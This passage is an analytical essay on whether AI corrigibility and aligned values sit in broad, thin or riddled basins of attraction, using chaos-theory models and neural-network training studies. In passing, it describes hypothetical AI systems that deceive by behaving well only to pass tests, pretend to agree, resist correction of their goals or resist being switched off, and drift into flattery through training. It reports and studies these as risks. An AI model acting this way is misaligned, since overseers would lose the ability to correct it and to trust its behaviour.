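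The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, suggests a way to make the step from lake to ocean smaller. He was answering a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but the suggestion applies here too. Developers could raise a system's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it that opportunity. That way, it would never need to face high stakes with untested abilities. This doesn't help if the system is behaving well only to pass the tests, which worries Carlsmith a great deal.

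### Stability in every direction

Another argument for a thin basin is based on how many ways a system can change. If corrigibility is an attractor for a corrigible network with a million weights, the network must return to it after drifting along any of a million dimensions. If this holds for each dimension independently with probability 99.99%, the probability that it holds for all of them is about 4 in 10^44.

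Combinations of faults add further conditions. Let *a* be an error in the system's idea of what people want and *b* an error in how it monitors itself, and suppose that

a′ = 0.8a + 0.4b

b′ = 0.4a + 0.8b.

Each error shrinks by 20% per update if the other is held at zero. But if both start at 0.1, both grow by 20% per update, reaching 0.12 after the first, and testing one error at a time would miss this growth.

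The weak point is the assumption of independence. The same reasoning would show that valleys can't exist, since the ground at the bottom has to rise in infinitely many directions. Valleys exist because one geological process shapes all the slopes together. Similarly, the correcting rule from the previous section closes the same share k of the gap in every direction, so it works as well in a million dimensions as in two.

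But nobody has built a corrector that reliable. Even proponents of the argument accept that if developers could measure corrigibility perfectly, they could train against that measure and the number of dimensions wouldn't matter. Without such a measure, the pull toward corrigibility depends largely on the AI. It has to understand what corrigibility is, want to keep it, and know itself well enough to notice when it is becoming less corrigible. All of this is part of the state being updated, so an update can damage it. The objection therefore still applies, but only to the few directions of drift that disable the corrector.

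Another reply is that real updates don't change a network along all million dimensions. Most possible changes would make the network worse, so training and deliberate self-modification probably stay within relatively few directions. If there are twenty such directions, and each independently has a 99% chance of being stable, the chance that all are stable is 82%. But each new insight an AI has may change it in a slightly different way, so twenty may be far too few. The directions in which updates tend to move a network may also be the harmful ones, as in Springer and colleagues' model of fine-tuning.

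The counting argument is weakest for changes that the AI chooses. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, but people rarely break one, because they know how to handle it. Likewise, an AI that wants to stay corrigible can refuse a modification that it expects to make it less corrigible, as most people would refuse a pill that made them slightly more willing to commit murder.

### Keeping goals while learning

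Nobody chooses all the ways they change, because they don't know what a new fact or idea will do to them until they have understood it. This leads to the stronger claim that corrigibility isn't a stable attractor at all until someone works out how an agent can keep its goals while it learns and reflects.

An AI that tries to do whatever its supervisor wants could stop being fully corrigible without making a factual error or setting out to change its goals. For example, it might read more psychology and come to understand how much she loves her best friend. Because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it might begin to care about the friend too, and decide to obey her in everything unless she tries to hurt the friend. If she later told it to drop that exception, it might refuse or pretend to agree.

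Defenders of the broad basin reply that any goal could drift in this way, so such drift is no special reason to doubt corrigibility. They also expect more capable agents to be better at preserving their goals, just as an adult who knows that certain buttons scramble the brain will avoid them, while a toddler surrounded by them will press some. But an AI might become able to do great damage before it can keep its goals steady, and greater capability alone wouldn't reverse that order.

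The story also separates two claims that the term "broad basin" tends to merge: that a corrigible agent stays corrigible, and that a partly corrigible agent helps people make it fully corrigible, as Harms expects of one that is 90% corrigible. The first could be true of an agent even if the second is false of similar agents. For example, an AI might do whatever its supervisor wants, except that it won't let the frogs of the Amazon go extinct. The exception would almost never come up, so the AI would seem more than 99.9% corrigible from its behaviour, yet it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. Whether it counts as close to full corrigibility depends on how one measures distance, and a measure based on everyday behaviour would wrongly place it well inside the basin.

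### Fragile outcomes and diverging values

Many people who expect alignment to be hard also believe that human value is fragile. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, separates two ideas behind this belief. The first, which he calls value fragility, is the claim that slightly different value systems lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimisation. The second is that two agents whose preferences and convictions differ slightly would still disagree after each had reflected on what it really values.

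Either claim could be true without the other. A wide range of minds might converge on the same values after reflection, even if a small error in those values would ruin a world optimised for them. Or small differences in values might survive reflection but matter little in practice. Only the claim about reflection concerns basins of attraction, because it describes how values change under repeated updates. Those updates are the agent's own reflection, so resolving the claim wouldn't settle what happens under fine-tuning.

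Carlsmith's best guess is that the claim about reflection is false, at least for small variations on a single person. He expects that these would often end up with the same values. He also thinks some values are more fragile than others. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will also satisfy one that wants at least one, and an agent that cares a little about what others want may leave them reasonably well off.

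Value fragility still matters to the question about basins, because if small errors are disastrous, the tolerance for a value-stable configuration has to be tiny. A system with a broad basin could settle at a small residual error, as in the toy model with a steady source of mistakes, and even that error might be unacceptable.

Corrigibility may tolerate more error than values do. In his later essay, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that values must be exactly right in an AI that optimises the long-term future as hard as it can. But he thinks an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power has an easier task, closer to recognising photographs of cats than to producing the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier can have a strange concept of a cat and still label nearly every photograph correctly, and an AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty might still turn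 down every dishonest plan it meets. He says he hasn't seen an argument for the fragility of corrigibility comparable to the one for the fragility of value. Gillen's post partly fills this gap by describing how two sets of motives could match throughout testing and diverge later, but it doesn't show that a small difference would usually end in catastrophe.

### What the fragility theorems prove

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove several results about the first of Carlsmith's two ideas in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, researchers check that an agent's values resemble human values and then let the agent optimise the world. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if the expected value of the world to humans falls to the lowest possible level as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities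 and method of optimisation.

The simplest version has N possible states of the world, each with a human value between 0 and 1. The researchers can guarantee only that the agent disagrees with humans about at most a share d of the states. If human values vary and no state is perfect, catastrophic values can satisfy this guarantee exactly when d ≥ 1/N, so a single disagreement is enough. If m states are perfect and humans assign at least three different values, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/N. With 1,000 states, 100 of them perfect, the agent would have to disagree with humans about at least 101.

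Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. The table shows the expected human value if all four settings start out equally likely and the agent weights each by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for that setting and k is its optimising power.

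| Optimising power k | Agent with human values | Agent that values the crash at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

A weak optimiser with this flaw does little harm. Such flaws become harder to rule out as the number of switches grows. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so the researchers would have to keep the rate of disagreement below one in a million.

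A second theorem covers a continuous range of states, where human values and the agent's values are both continuous functions that range from 0 to 1. The requirement is now that the agent's values rarely differ from human values by more than some tolerance, on states drawn from a smooth probability distribution. However strict this requirement is, some catastrophic values satisfy it. The proof constructs such values by adding a very narrow spike to human values at the worst possible state. Random sampling will almost always miss the spike, but a strong enough optimiser will find it.

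The remaining case is an agent that cares about everything humans care about but makes different trade-offs. An agent running a restaurant, for example, might value both the number of meals served and customers' enjoyment of them, yet give up all the enjoyment to serve more meals. An outcome is efficient if improving any attribute would mean giving up some of another. For a bounded range of possibilities, Cross and colleagues prove that an agent with different trade-offs can push human value down to a given level or below exactly when some efficient outcome is already that bad for humans.

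These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass a check, but not how often training would produce them. The paper calls the spike unnatural and predicts that, under a strict check, most natural candidates would be well aligned. The theorems also assume that the agent's values stay fixed while it optimises, so they apply equally to a system at the centre of a broad basin and to one in a thin basin, and they can't show which kind of basin good values have.

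### A thin basin can have a smooth edge

The thin-basin and riddled-basin views both imply that closeness to good values is not enough reason to trust a system, and that a system can behave well for a long time and still end badly. They differ on what greater precision would achieve.

Suppose the basin is a strip 0.002 units wide across a square with sides 2 units long. A random start has one chance in a thousand of landing in it. But a start on the centre line is surrounded by a safe disc of radius 0.001, whereas no start in a riddled basin has a safe disc of any size. The strip's edges are smooth, so the uncertainty exponent φ is 1, and at distances much smaller than the strip's width, greater precision in choosing the start helps as much as it would in a broad basin.

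Even if the counting argument succeeded, it would show only that the basin is small, not that it is riddled. In many dimensions, a basin can fill a tiny fraction of the space and still leave some room for error. If it covers a tenth of the range in each of 100 directions, it fills only one part in 10^100 of the space. Blind search would almost certainly miss it, but developers who could aim to within a few per cent of the range in every direction would land inside.

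Gillen's argument also gives no reason to expect two almost identical models to end up with different values. They would probably share hidden faults and lose their corrigibility in much the same way once those faults mattered. Aiming more accurately for a sound starting point would then help, provided that developers could distinguish it from one that merely passes the tests.

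## The case that the basin is riddled

If good values have a riddled basin, almost identical models can end up with different values. Mathematicians have proved that some simple systems behave this way. The case that an AI system's values do too rests on an analogy with those systems, and its strength depends on the conditions the proofs require.

Sommerer (1995), in *The End of Classical Determinism*, traces the idea to a computer picture in which the mathematician James Alexander noticed two attractors that appeared to cross, which should have been impossible. At every magnification, each attractor's basin seemed to be full of holes belonging to the other's basin. In 1992 Alexander, James Yorke, Zhiping You and Ittai Kan proved that the holes were real. Other researchers suspected that the holes came from a lack of smoothness in the map Alexander had used, in which case they might have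 no bearing on mechanics.

Sommerer and the physicist Edward Ott therefore looked for an example in ordinary mechanics and found one in 1993. A particle moves with friction over a landscape with two valleys while a regular force pushes it back and forth. It always ends up moving chaotically in one valley or the other. Which valley it ends up in depends so sensitively on its starting point that placing the particle ten billion times more precisely would reduce the uncertainty about the outcome by only about a quarter.

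### What counts as riddled

Milnor's definition of an attractor, unlike the textbook one, allows riddled basins. Milnor made it broad to cover cases like the map x → x² − c, with c ≈ 1.4012. Almost every starting point in a certain interval converges to the same intricate set of points, but starting points that never converge to it lie arbitrarily close to every point of the interval. By most earlier definitions this map has no attractor, even though it is clear where a randomly chosen starting point will go. The points that fail to converge have zero total length in this example, whereas in a riddled basin they take up a positive volume of every disc.

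*The occurrence of riddled basins and blowout bifurcations* (Rabiee, Ghane and colleagues, 2021) also defines a weaker property, local riddling. It holds if the attractor A has a fixed neighbourhood U such that, arbitrarily close to every point of A, a positive volume of starting points leaves U at some time. Those points may later return.

A basin isn't necessarily riddled just because some points close to its attractor escape. Milnor's rule θ → θ + sin²θ moves points around a circle and has attractors at 0 and π. Points just past either attractor move on to the other, so each has escaping points arbitrarily close to it. Yet each basin is a half-circle, and a point in the middle of it can be shifted well to either side without leaving the basin.

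### A solvable example

Let each state be a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The number y is the distance from an attractor at y = 0, and x determines what the next update does to y:

If x < 0.55, then x → x/0.55 and y → y/2.

If x ≥ 0.55, then x → (x − 0.55)/0.45 and y → 2y.

If y reaches 1, a rival attractor captures the system for good.

The rule for x stretches each of its two branches over the whole interval, so small differences in x roughly double at every update. For a randomly chosen x, the sequence of branches has the same statistics as tosses of a coin that comes up "halve" 55% of the time and "double" 45% of the time. The transverse Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small values of y grow or shrink, is

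λ⊥ = 0.55 ln(1/2) + 0.45 ln 2 = −0.1 ln 2 ≈ −0.069.

It is negative, so y typically shrinks. A hundred updates include about 55 halvings and 45 doublings, which make y about a thousand times smaller. But the plain average of the multipliers is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.175. Across many systems that all start with a tiny y, the mean would at first rise by 17.5% per update while the typical value fell, because a few systems with unusually many doublings would dominate the mean.

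A system that starts at y = 2^(−k) escapes if at some point it has had k more doublings than halvings. Let s be the chance of ever getting one doubling ahead. Either the first update is a doubling, or it is a halving and the system then has to gain two levels, so

s = 0.45 + 0.55s².

The solutions are 1 and 0.45/0.55. The smaller one applies because halvings are more common than doublings. Gaining k levels means gaining one level k times, so the chance of escape is (0.45/0.55)^k, which is 13% at k = 10 and 1.8% at k = 20. Over the whole square, 69% of starts escape and 31% converge to y = 0, which is therefore an attractor in Milnor's sense.

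Every disc around a start in that 31% contains starts that escape. For a start in the basin with y = 2^(−10), the starts that share its y and its first 12 branches fill an interval of x at most 0.55^12 ≈ 0.0008 wide, so they all lie within 0.001 of it. The 12 updates spread this interval over the full range of x and multiply y by the same factor for all of them, at least 2^(−12). These starts then behave like random starts at a height of 2^(−22) or more, so at least 1.2% of them escape. For a distance of a millionth, the same argument needs 24 updates, and at least 0.1% escape. The share stays above zero for any distance, however small.

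Unlike the basin of the good outcome, the rival's basin has no such holes, so the bad outcome is robust in this example. A system that escapes does so after a finite number of updates, and its close neighbours take the same branches and escape too.

### How the escape routes multiply

The second branch maps x = 1 to itself, so if x starts at 1, y doubles at every update. If x starts within 0.45^k of 1, y doubles k times in a row, which is enough to escape from a height of 2^(−k). These starting points form a wedge with its tip on the attractor at (1, 0). At a height of 2^(−10), the wedge covers only 0.034% of the line, far less than the 13% that escapes.

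The rest comes from copies of the wedge. Each value of x has one predecessor on each branch, so the starting points that land in the wedge after one update form two narrower wedges, those that land there after two updates form four, and so on. The tips of these copies are the points of the attractor that eventually reach x = 1. They lie arbitrarily close to every point of the line y = 0, so a single unstable point is enough to put holes throughout the basin.

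Kan (1994) used a similar copying argument in *Open sets of diffeomorphisms having two attractors* to prove that two basins can be intermingled, each riddled with the other. His map acts on a ring whose two boundary circles, z = 0 and z = 1, are the attractors. Each update triples the angle x and changes z to z + cos(2πx)(z/32)(1 − z). Near z = 0, this multiplies z by a factor between 31/32 and 33/32. Gains and losses are equally common, but a gain of 1/32 followed by a loss of 1/32 leaves a small net loss, so the circle z = 0 attracts nearby points on average.

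The push towards z = 0 is strongest at x = 1/2. Kan took vertical segments of starting points that end at z = 0 and traced them backwards near x = 1/2 until they stretched almost all the way across the ring. He then traced these tall segments further back, to 3, then 9, then 27 evenly spaced positions and so on, until they appeared in every region. By symmetry, starting points that end at z = 1 also appear in every region.

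For the general case, Ott, Sommerer and their colleagues treated the logarithm of y as a random walk. In the formulas from their 1993 and 1994 papers, which *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* restates, the share of starts at distance y that escape is proportional to y^η, with

η = |λ⊥|/D and φ = λ⊥²/(4Dλ∥).

D is half the variance that each update adds to ln y, λ∥ is the average rate at which small differences in x grow, and φ is the uncertainty exponent. In the solvable example, D ≈ 0.238 and λ∥ ≈ 0.69, so the formulas give η ≈ 0.29 and φ ≈ 0.007. The value for η matches the exact answer to two decimal places.

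These two exponents describe different ways of improving a start. Making y eleven times smaller halves the chance of escape. Matching two starts in x ten billion times more closely lowers the chance that they end differently by only about 15%. Starting closer to the attractor therefore helps, even in a riddled basin, but a developer can't tell in advance which starts at a given distance will escape.

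### The conditions for riddling

The example meets all the standard requirements that *Intermingled basins in coupled Lorenz systems* (2011) lists. The system must have a smooth invariant subspace (a lower-dimensional surface or line that trajectories never leave once they are exactly on it) that contains a chaotic attractor. The attractor must attract nearby trajectories on average, so its transverse exponents are negative. But some orbits inside it must repel nearby trajectories, which makes the exponent positive over some finite stretches of time. There must also be another final state, chaotic or not, outside the subspace.

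Each orbit inside the attractor has its own transverse exponent. *Transverse instability for non-normal parameters* describes how to classify an attractor by where zero falls among these exponents. If they are all negative, every start close enough to the attractor converges to it. Rabiee and colleagues restate a theorem by Peter Ashwin, Jorge Buescu and Ian Stewart that covers the mixed case. If typical orbits have a negative exponent but orbits with exponents above some positive number lie close to every point of the attractor, the attractor is still a Milnor attractor and its basin is locally riddled. If typical orbits have a positive exponent, almost every nearby start leaves.

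Ott and Sommerer named the loss of average attraction a blowout bifurcation. In Rabiee and colleagues' two-branch map, lowering one parameter from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the transverse exponent of one attractor from about −0.05 to +0.02, and the area of its basin falls from a positive value to zero. In the solvable example, the blowout happens when doublings become as common as halvings.

| Updates that double y | λ⊥ | Escape from y = 2^(−10) | Escape from y = 2^(−20) | All starts that escape |
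|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 45% | −0.07 | 13% | 1.8% | 69% |
| 40% | −0.14 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 50% |
| 30% | −0.28 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 23 million | 27% |
| 10% | −0.55 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 10^19 | 6% |

The basin is riddled in every row except the first, where no basin is left. With 10% doublings, though, a system that starts near the attractor is almost certain to converge to it.

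Riddling can also begin without much visible effect. Lai, Grebogi and colleagues (1996) found that it starts when a single periodic orbit in the attractor, usually a short one, begins to repel nearby states. *Chaotic Switching In The Minimal Pendula Network* (2026) describes this in a network of coupled pendulums. Before the change, each of several equivalent patterns of motion was surrounded by large regions of starting states that all led to it, and the borders between the basins were fractal. Afterwards the basins were riddled, but at first the network switched between patterns only very rarely.

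### What the example would mean for values

If the example is applied to an AI system, y is the system's deviation from aligned values, and x is the varying content of its updates and anything else in its state that affects what the next update does. A halving is an update that corrects part of the deviation, and a doubling is one that amplifies it. For instance, a model that flatters users slightly might get higher ratings for its flattering answers, and training on those ratings would make it flatter them more. The rival attractor would be a configuration in which the system no longer accepts correction.

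This is only an analogy, since nobody has derived such a map for a real model. But its central assumption, that updates correct errors on average while some sequences of updates amplify them, is plausible. Peng and colleagues' fine-tuning results at least suggest that the direction of an update's effect depends on the data.

Riddling also requires that updates can amplify arbitrarily small deviations, and that amplifying updates can follow one another in runs of any length. In the earlier model of error correction, small errors shrank by a fifth at every update and never grew, so that basin was solid. Similarly, if the doublings in the solvable example could never multiply y by more than 32 overall, every start with y below 1/32 would be safe. Developers could provide such a limit by reliably noticing and reversing bad runs of updates.

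Riddling also requires the content of the updates to depend sensitively on the system's starting state. If developers fix all the training data in advance, and the data alone determine whether an update corrects or amplifies, two nearly identical models will go through the same halvings and doublings and almost always reach the same outcome. They could reach different outcomes if each wrote its own training examples or tools, because a tiny difference between them might change what one wrote, and therefore every later update. Riddling is thus more plausible for systems that help to choose their own updates, unless ordinary training is chaotic enough to serve as x.

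### The objection from exact invariance

The most serious objection is that, in the example, a system with no deviation (y = 0) never acquires one, because half of zero and twice zero are both zero. For values, this would mean that no update ever introduces an error into a perfectly aligned system. Real fine-tuning almost certainly introduces errors, and an agent that tried to preserve its values exactly would still make copying mistakes.

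Exact invariance does occur in nature. *Periodic-orbit analysis* models two species of flour beetle that compete for the same food. In laboratory cultures, one species always wiped out the other, but the survivor varied between cultures that started out almost alike. In the model, the total population is chaotic and the basins for the two outcomes are intermingled. The model's invariant lines are exact because an extinct species has no offspring. Unlike an extinct species, misalignment can appear where there was none before.

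The proofs depend on this exactness. Kan showed that intermingling survives any sufficiently small change to his map, provided the changed map still sends the boundary to itself. *Holder properties of perturbed skew products and Fubini regained* (2010) gives a new proof for maps of the ring, with the same restriction. Sommerer notes that an invariant surface usually requires a symmetry. In a system without symmetry, *Riddled Basins and Unstable Dimension Variability in Chaotic Systems* (2001) found a riddled basin only at a single bifurcation point, beyond which the attractor stopped attracting.

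Neural networks have exact symmetries. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates in ordinary gradient descent, so they stay identical. Ly and Gong base their argument on invariant subspaces of this kind. But a model can have duplicate neurons whether its values are good or terrible. Nobody has identified a symmetry that keeps a network exactly aligned, and there is no obvious reason to expect one. So good values as a whole probably don't have a riddled basin in the strict sense.

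### What noise and small asymmetries do

If the invariance is only approximate, trajectories can't settle permanently on the attractor. In *The Bubbling Transition*, Venkataramani, Hunt and Ott (1996) found that near the onset of riddling, noise or a slight asymmetry replaces the attractor with either a long chaotic transient or intermittent bursts. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) explains that which one occurs depends on whether anything sends escaping trajectories back. For an AI system, bursts would be occasional lapses from which it recovered, while a transient would be a long period of good behaviour that ended permanently.

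The solvable example shows how long such a period can last. Suppose no correction is perfect, so that y never falls below 2^(−20), about one millionth. A run of doublings long enough to carry y from there to 1 will eventually occur, so almost every system escapes. Starting from the minimum, escape takes about 2,800 updates on average. Making the minimum a thousand times smaller extends the average to about 22,000, and only a minimum of exactly zero would prevent escape. With any minimum above zero, the basin of good values has no volume, so it is not strictly a riddled basin.

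But a company that made a thousand updates wouldn't see that final state. By then a little over a quarter of the systems would have escaped, and which ones escaped would depend on differences in x far too small for a computer to store. A map of outcomes at that point would look riddled at every scale anyone could examine.

Riddled basins also appear in some climate models. Seshadri and Stainforth (2023), in *Challenges of long-term AMOC prediction due to riddled basins*, studied simplified models of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Symmetries in the models produced riddled basins for a strong and a weak circulation. Breaking the symmetries made the final state perfectly predictable from the initial conditions, but whether the circulation would be strong or weak before then remained uncertain for centuries. If an AI system's values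 behaved like this, knowing where they would eventually settle would be little help to people relying on the system before then.

Some systems look riddled without having any symmetry. *Riddled-like Basin in Two-Dimensional Map for Bouncing Motion of an Inelastic Particle* describes a particle bouncing on a vibrating board that can settle into either of two repeating patterns. The region that leads directly to one of them is tiny, so most trajectories wander chaotically for a very long time before reaching either. The basin doesn't meet the definition of riddling, but almost no direct measurement of its shape can distinguish it from one that does. A riddled-like basin is probably a better model for values than an exactly riddled one, because it requires only long, chaotic wandering before the system settles.

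Chaotic transients can last a very long time. In *Superpersistent chaotic transients*, Lai (2010) describes a class whose average lifetime is proportional to exp[C(p − p_c)^(−χ)], where p is a system parameter, p_c is its critical value, and C and χ are positive constants. If C = 1 and χ = 2/3, for example, reducing p − p_c from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the average lifetime from about 100 updates to about two billion.

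The effects of noise and asymmetry vary between systems. Lai, Grebogi and colleagues found that just after riddling begins, breaking the symmetry causes only an extraordinarily small fraction of trajectories to diverge, perhaps too few to matter. But Lai and Grebogi (1996) showed that arbitrarily small noise can produce riddling around an attractor that would otherwise repel its surroundings. According to Sommerer, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory also demonstrated riddled basins in coupled electronic circuits, even though no two real circuits are exactly alike.

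Unpredictable outcomes alone would not show that the basin of a system's values was riddled or nearly so, because randomness can also produce them. Biologists traditionally explain the beetle results by random differences in the founding insects' genes, survival and breeding. Random errors could likewise lead two training runs to different values. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to remove the randomness and test whether the outcomes still diverged.

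If values are nearly riddled, one good result is weak evidence about the next model, even when the two start out almost identical. Developers would need to repeat the whole sequence of updates many times and count the failures. They would also gain more from strengthening correction than from matching starting points more closely. In the solvable example, reducing the share of amplifying updates from 45% to 40% lowers the chance of escape from y = 2^(−10) from 13% to 1.7%. Reducing the initial deviation a thousandfold has almost the same effect. When imperfect correction keeps y above one millionth, the same reduction in amplifying updates extends the average time to escape from about 2,800 updates to about 50,000.

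## Evidence of riddled basins in neural network training

Researchers had found fractals in neural network training before anyone reported riddled basins there. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) repeatedly trained a network with 272 weights, changing only two settings, usually the learning rates (step sizes) of its two layers. He mapped which pairs of settings kept the error bounded and which let it grow without limit, then magnified the border between them. The border stayed intricate over more than ten orders of magnitude in all six versions of the experiment.

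*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) looks for similar borders in transformers, the type of network behind language models, and reports dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. On a two-dimensional map, those dimensions correspond to an uncertainty exponent φ between 0.83 and 0.02. A fractal border doesn't require a complicated network. In *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, Liu (2024) added disturbances to a loss function and found that the border became fractal once they were rough enough to make the function non-convex, no longer shaped like a simple bowl.

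These borders are ordinary fractals with zero area. They separate successful training runs from failed ones, and nobody deploys a model from a failed run. Riddling would matter more for values because it could separate runs that all look successful.

Ly and Gong trained tens of thousands of deep networks to look for riddling. They also studied a network with only four weights, where they could check the mathematical conditions for riddling. They first posted the paper in October 2025 and have since revised and retitled it.

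### A network with four weights

The small network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight, passes the result through the S-shaped function tanh and multiplies it by a second weight. The network adds the two results. Ly and Gong trained it to fit eight random data points, using all eight at every step so that the training steps involved no randomness.

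Identical neurons stay identical, so the states in which the two neurons match form an invariant plane in the four-dimensional weight space. On a second invariant plane, one neuron's weights are the negatives of the other's. Most random starts end up on one of these two planes, although some diverge to infinity at large learning rates.

At a learning rate of 2.7, the weights move chaotically within the plane and never settle. Small differences within the plane grow by about 13% per step (λ∥ = 0.119). Small displacements away from the plane shrink by about 2% per step on average (λ⊥ = −0.019), but not over every stretch of training. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a learning rate of 2.5, nearby states were pushed away from the plane over 25% of 32-step stretches and 0.8% of 512-step stretches. Ly and Gong infer from such stretches that the attractor contains repelling orbits.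 Together with the attractor on the other plane, this completes the conditions for riddling.

They then trained the network from a fine grid of starting points and mapped which plane each one led to. Starting points that led to different planes remained mixed at every magnification they tried, so they describe the two basins as intermingled. They measured φ as 0.080 by training 10,000 pairs of nearby starting points at each distance ε.

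The random-walk formula of Ott, Sommerer and their colleagues, φ = λ⊥²/(4Dλ∥), predicts 0.042, about half the measured value. *Stability index, uncertainty exponent, and thermodynamic formalism for intermingled basins* (Keller, 2015) suggests why. The formula uses one random walk, which is enough for a single riddled basin, but intermingled basins need a walk for each attractor. If we neglect the correlation between the walks, φ doubles to 0.085, which is close to the measured value.

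| Learning rate | λ⊥ | λ∥ | D | Formula | Doubled | Measured φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | −0.019 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.085 | 0.080 |
| 2.5 (earlier version) | −0.065 | 0.156 | 0.180 | 0.037 | 0.074 | 0.013 |

The agreement may be partly luck, because at a learning rate of 2.5 even the undoubled formula gives three times the measured value. According to *Intermingled basins in coupled Lorenz systems*, the formula should work when λ⊥ is close to zero, and at 2.5 λ⊥ is further from zero. The trajectory that Ly and Gong used to draw the attractor at 2.5 diverged to infinity after about 94,000 steps, so the apparent attractor was a very long transient.

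Riddling in this network depends on the learning rate. The basins are not riddled at a rate of 0.1, contain both solid and riddled regions at 1, and are fully riddled at 2.7. At 3, the chaotic attractor breaks down into a transient.

### Image classifiers

In their main experiment, Ly and Gong trained deep networks to classify handwritten digits. Each network used a design called VGG-12, with 12 layers and 12,036 weights. They gave half of the training images wrong labels, which made the task harder and shortened the experiments. During training, some neurons vanish, meaning that all their weights shrink towards zero. A neuron whose weights are exactly zero gets no further updates, so each set of vanished neurons defines an invariant subspace. Ly and Gong treated each set as a separate destination for training.

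Ly and Gong trained networks from a grid of starting points on one plane through weight space, and the networks reached 1,772 destinations. They then picked a point and trained 1,000 networks from random starts in a small region around it. They repeated this with smaller regions, down by ten orders of magnitude. The chance that two networks reached different destinations stayed just under one half, which gives φ = 0.000 ± 0.002.

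Another experiment flipped the last bit of a single weight, the smallest change a computer can store. About 61% of the altered networks reached one particular destination, and the rest went elsewhere. For two of these networks picked at random, there was therefore a 47.7% chance that only one reached it, compared with 50% if both outcomes were equally likely.

Ly and Gong repeated the measurement on ordinary processors (CPUs) to rule out hardware noise as the cause of this result. The graphics processors (GPUs) that normally train neural networks may add numbers in a different order on each run, which affects the rounding. On CPUs, where the same start always led to the same outcome, they again found φ = 0.000 ± 0.002. They had also fixed the order in which the networks saw the training images, so only the starting weights could explain the differences.

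This control rules out randomness, but ordinary chaos could also produce a flat f(ε). Each network trained for 30 passes through the data, or about 14,000 updates. If small differences grew by only 0.2% per update, a difference of one part in ten billion would become large before training ended. The outcome would then look unpredictable at every scale Ly and Gong tested, even if the basin under much longer training had solid regions.

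The destinations may not be final either, because Ly and Gong expect the map to change with further training even though accuracy has stabilised. They also couldn't calculate the stability of the attractors in such a large network, and they rely partly on other studies to argue that it meets the conditions for riddling. The deep-network results are therefore strong evidence of extreme sensitivity to the starting weights, but weaker evidence of riddling in the strict sense. Ly and Gong call this regime "riddling-like" in the revised paper.

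### Different weights, similar behaviour

Two networks can converge to different attractors and still behave alike. In the four-weight network, reversing the signs of both of a neuron's weights doesn't change its output, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Every network on one of the two competing planes therefore has a counterpart on the other that gives the same answer to every input. If values depended only on what the network computes, these two intermingled basins would count as one.

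Much the same may be true of the 1,772 destinations. Almost all of them differ in which neurons of a single layer vanished, and renumbering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what a network computes. More generally, if every destination counts as good, the basin of good outcomes is the union of all their basins, which can be solid even if each one is riddled. This was roughly true of accuracy, since apart from networks whose weights all shrank to zero, those on the grid performed well, with an average test accuracy of 97.6%.

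Ly and Gong therefore also measured churn, the share of test images on which two networks give different answers. Near-identical starts produced networks with 2.9% churn, which is higher than their error rate of about 2.4%, so two such networks can share at most about 40% of their mistakes. Two copies of a language model could likewise refuse harmful requests equally often but give in to different ones. A disagreement of 2.9% might not affect the models' values, or it might include the rare decisions that matter most, such as whether to resist being switched off.

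The functional uncertainty exponent applies the usual power law to a measure of behaviour, such as churn, rather than to destinations. In a version of the experiment with correct labels, churn averaged 3.5% and the exponent was 0.02 ± 0.01. At that exponent, moving two starting points a million times closer together would reduce churn by only about a quarter. Churn suddenly fell to zero below a certain distance, which Ly and Gong attribute to the limits of the computer's arithmetic.

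Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 was much more effective, cutting churn in this version to about 0.4%. With noisy labels, a rate of 0.1 gave the best accuracy and the fastest learning, so Ly and Gong propose a trade-off between performance and reproducibility. They didn't find that trade-off with correct labels.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, found a similar pattern in a simpler digit classifier. They trained copies of it at a learning rate of 10, with starting weights that differed by at most one part in a hundred million. The distance between the copies roughly doubled at each step for about 30 steps. Training was fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly every set of starting weights was sensitive to such small changes. Developers who choose the learning rate for speed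 might therefore unknowingly make their results harder to reproduce.

### Starting from a trained model

Most of these experiments varied the weights of networks that had not yet learned their task. A developer who fine-tunes a language model starts from weights that already encode its abilities and values, and training from there may be much less sensitive to such changes.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitive training is to small changes. They copied a network at different points in training, changed one copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. They measured the loss barrier, which is how far the error rises along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. At the start of training, changing a single weight created a large barrier. The same change had far less effect after only 0.5% of the training. Pretrained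 networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones.

More pretraining didn't always improve stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, from checkpoints saved at several stages of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable. They found a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model, on mathematics problems. In these experiments, though, smaller changes generally led to smaller barriers, whereas in a riddled basin making the change smaller should hardly matter.

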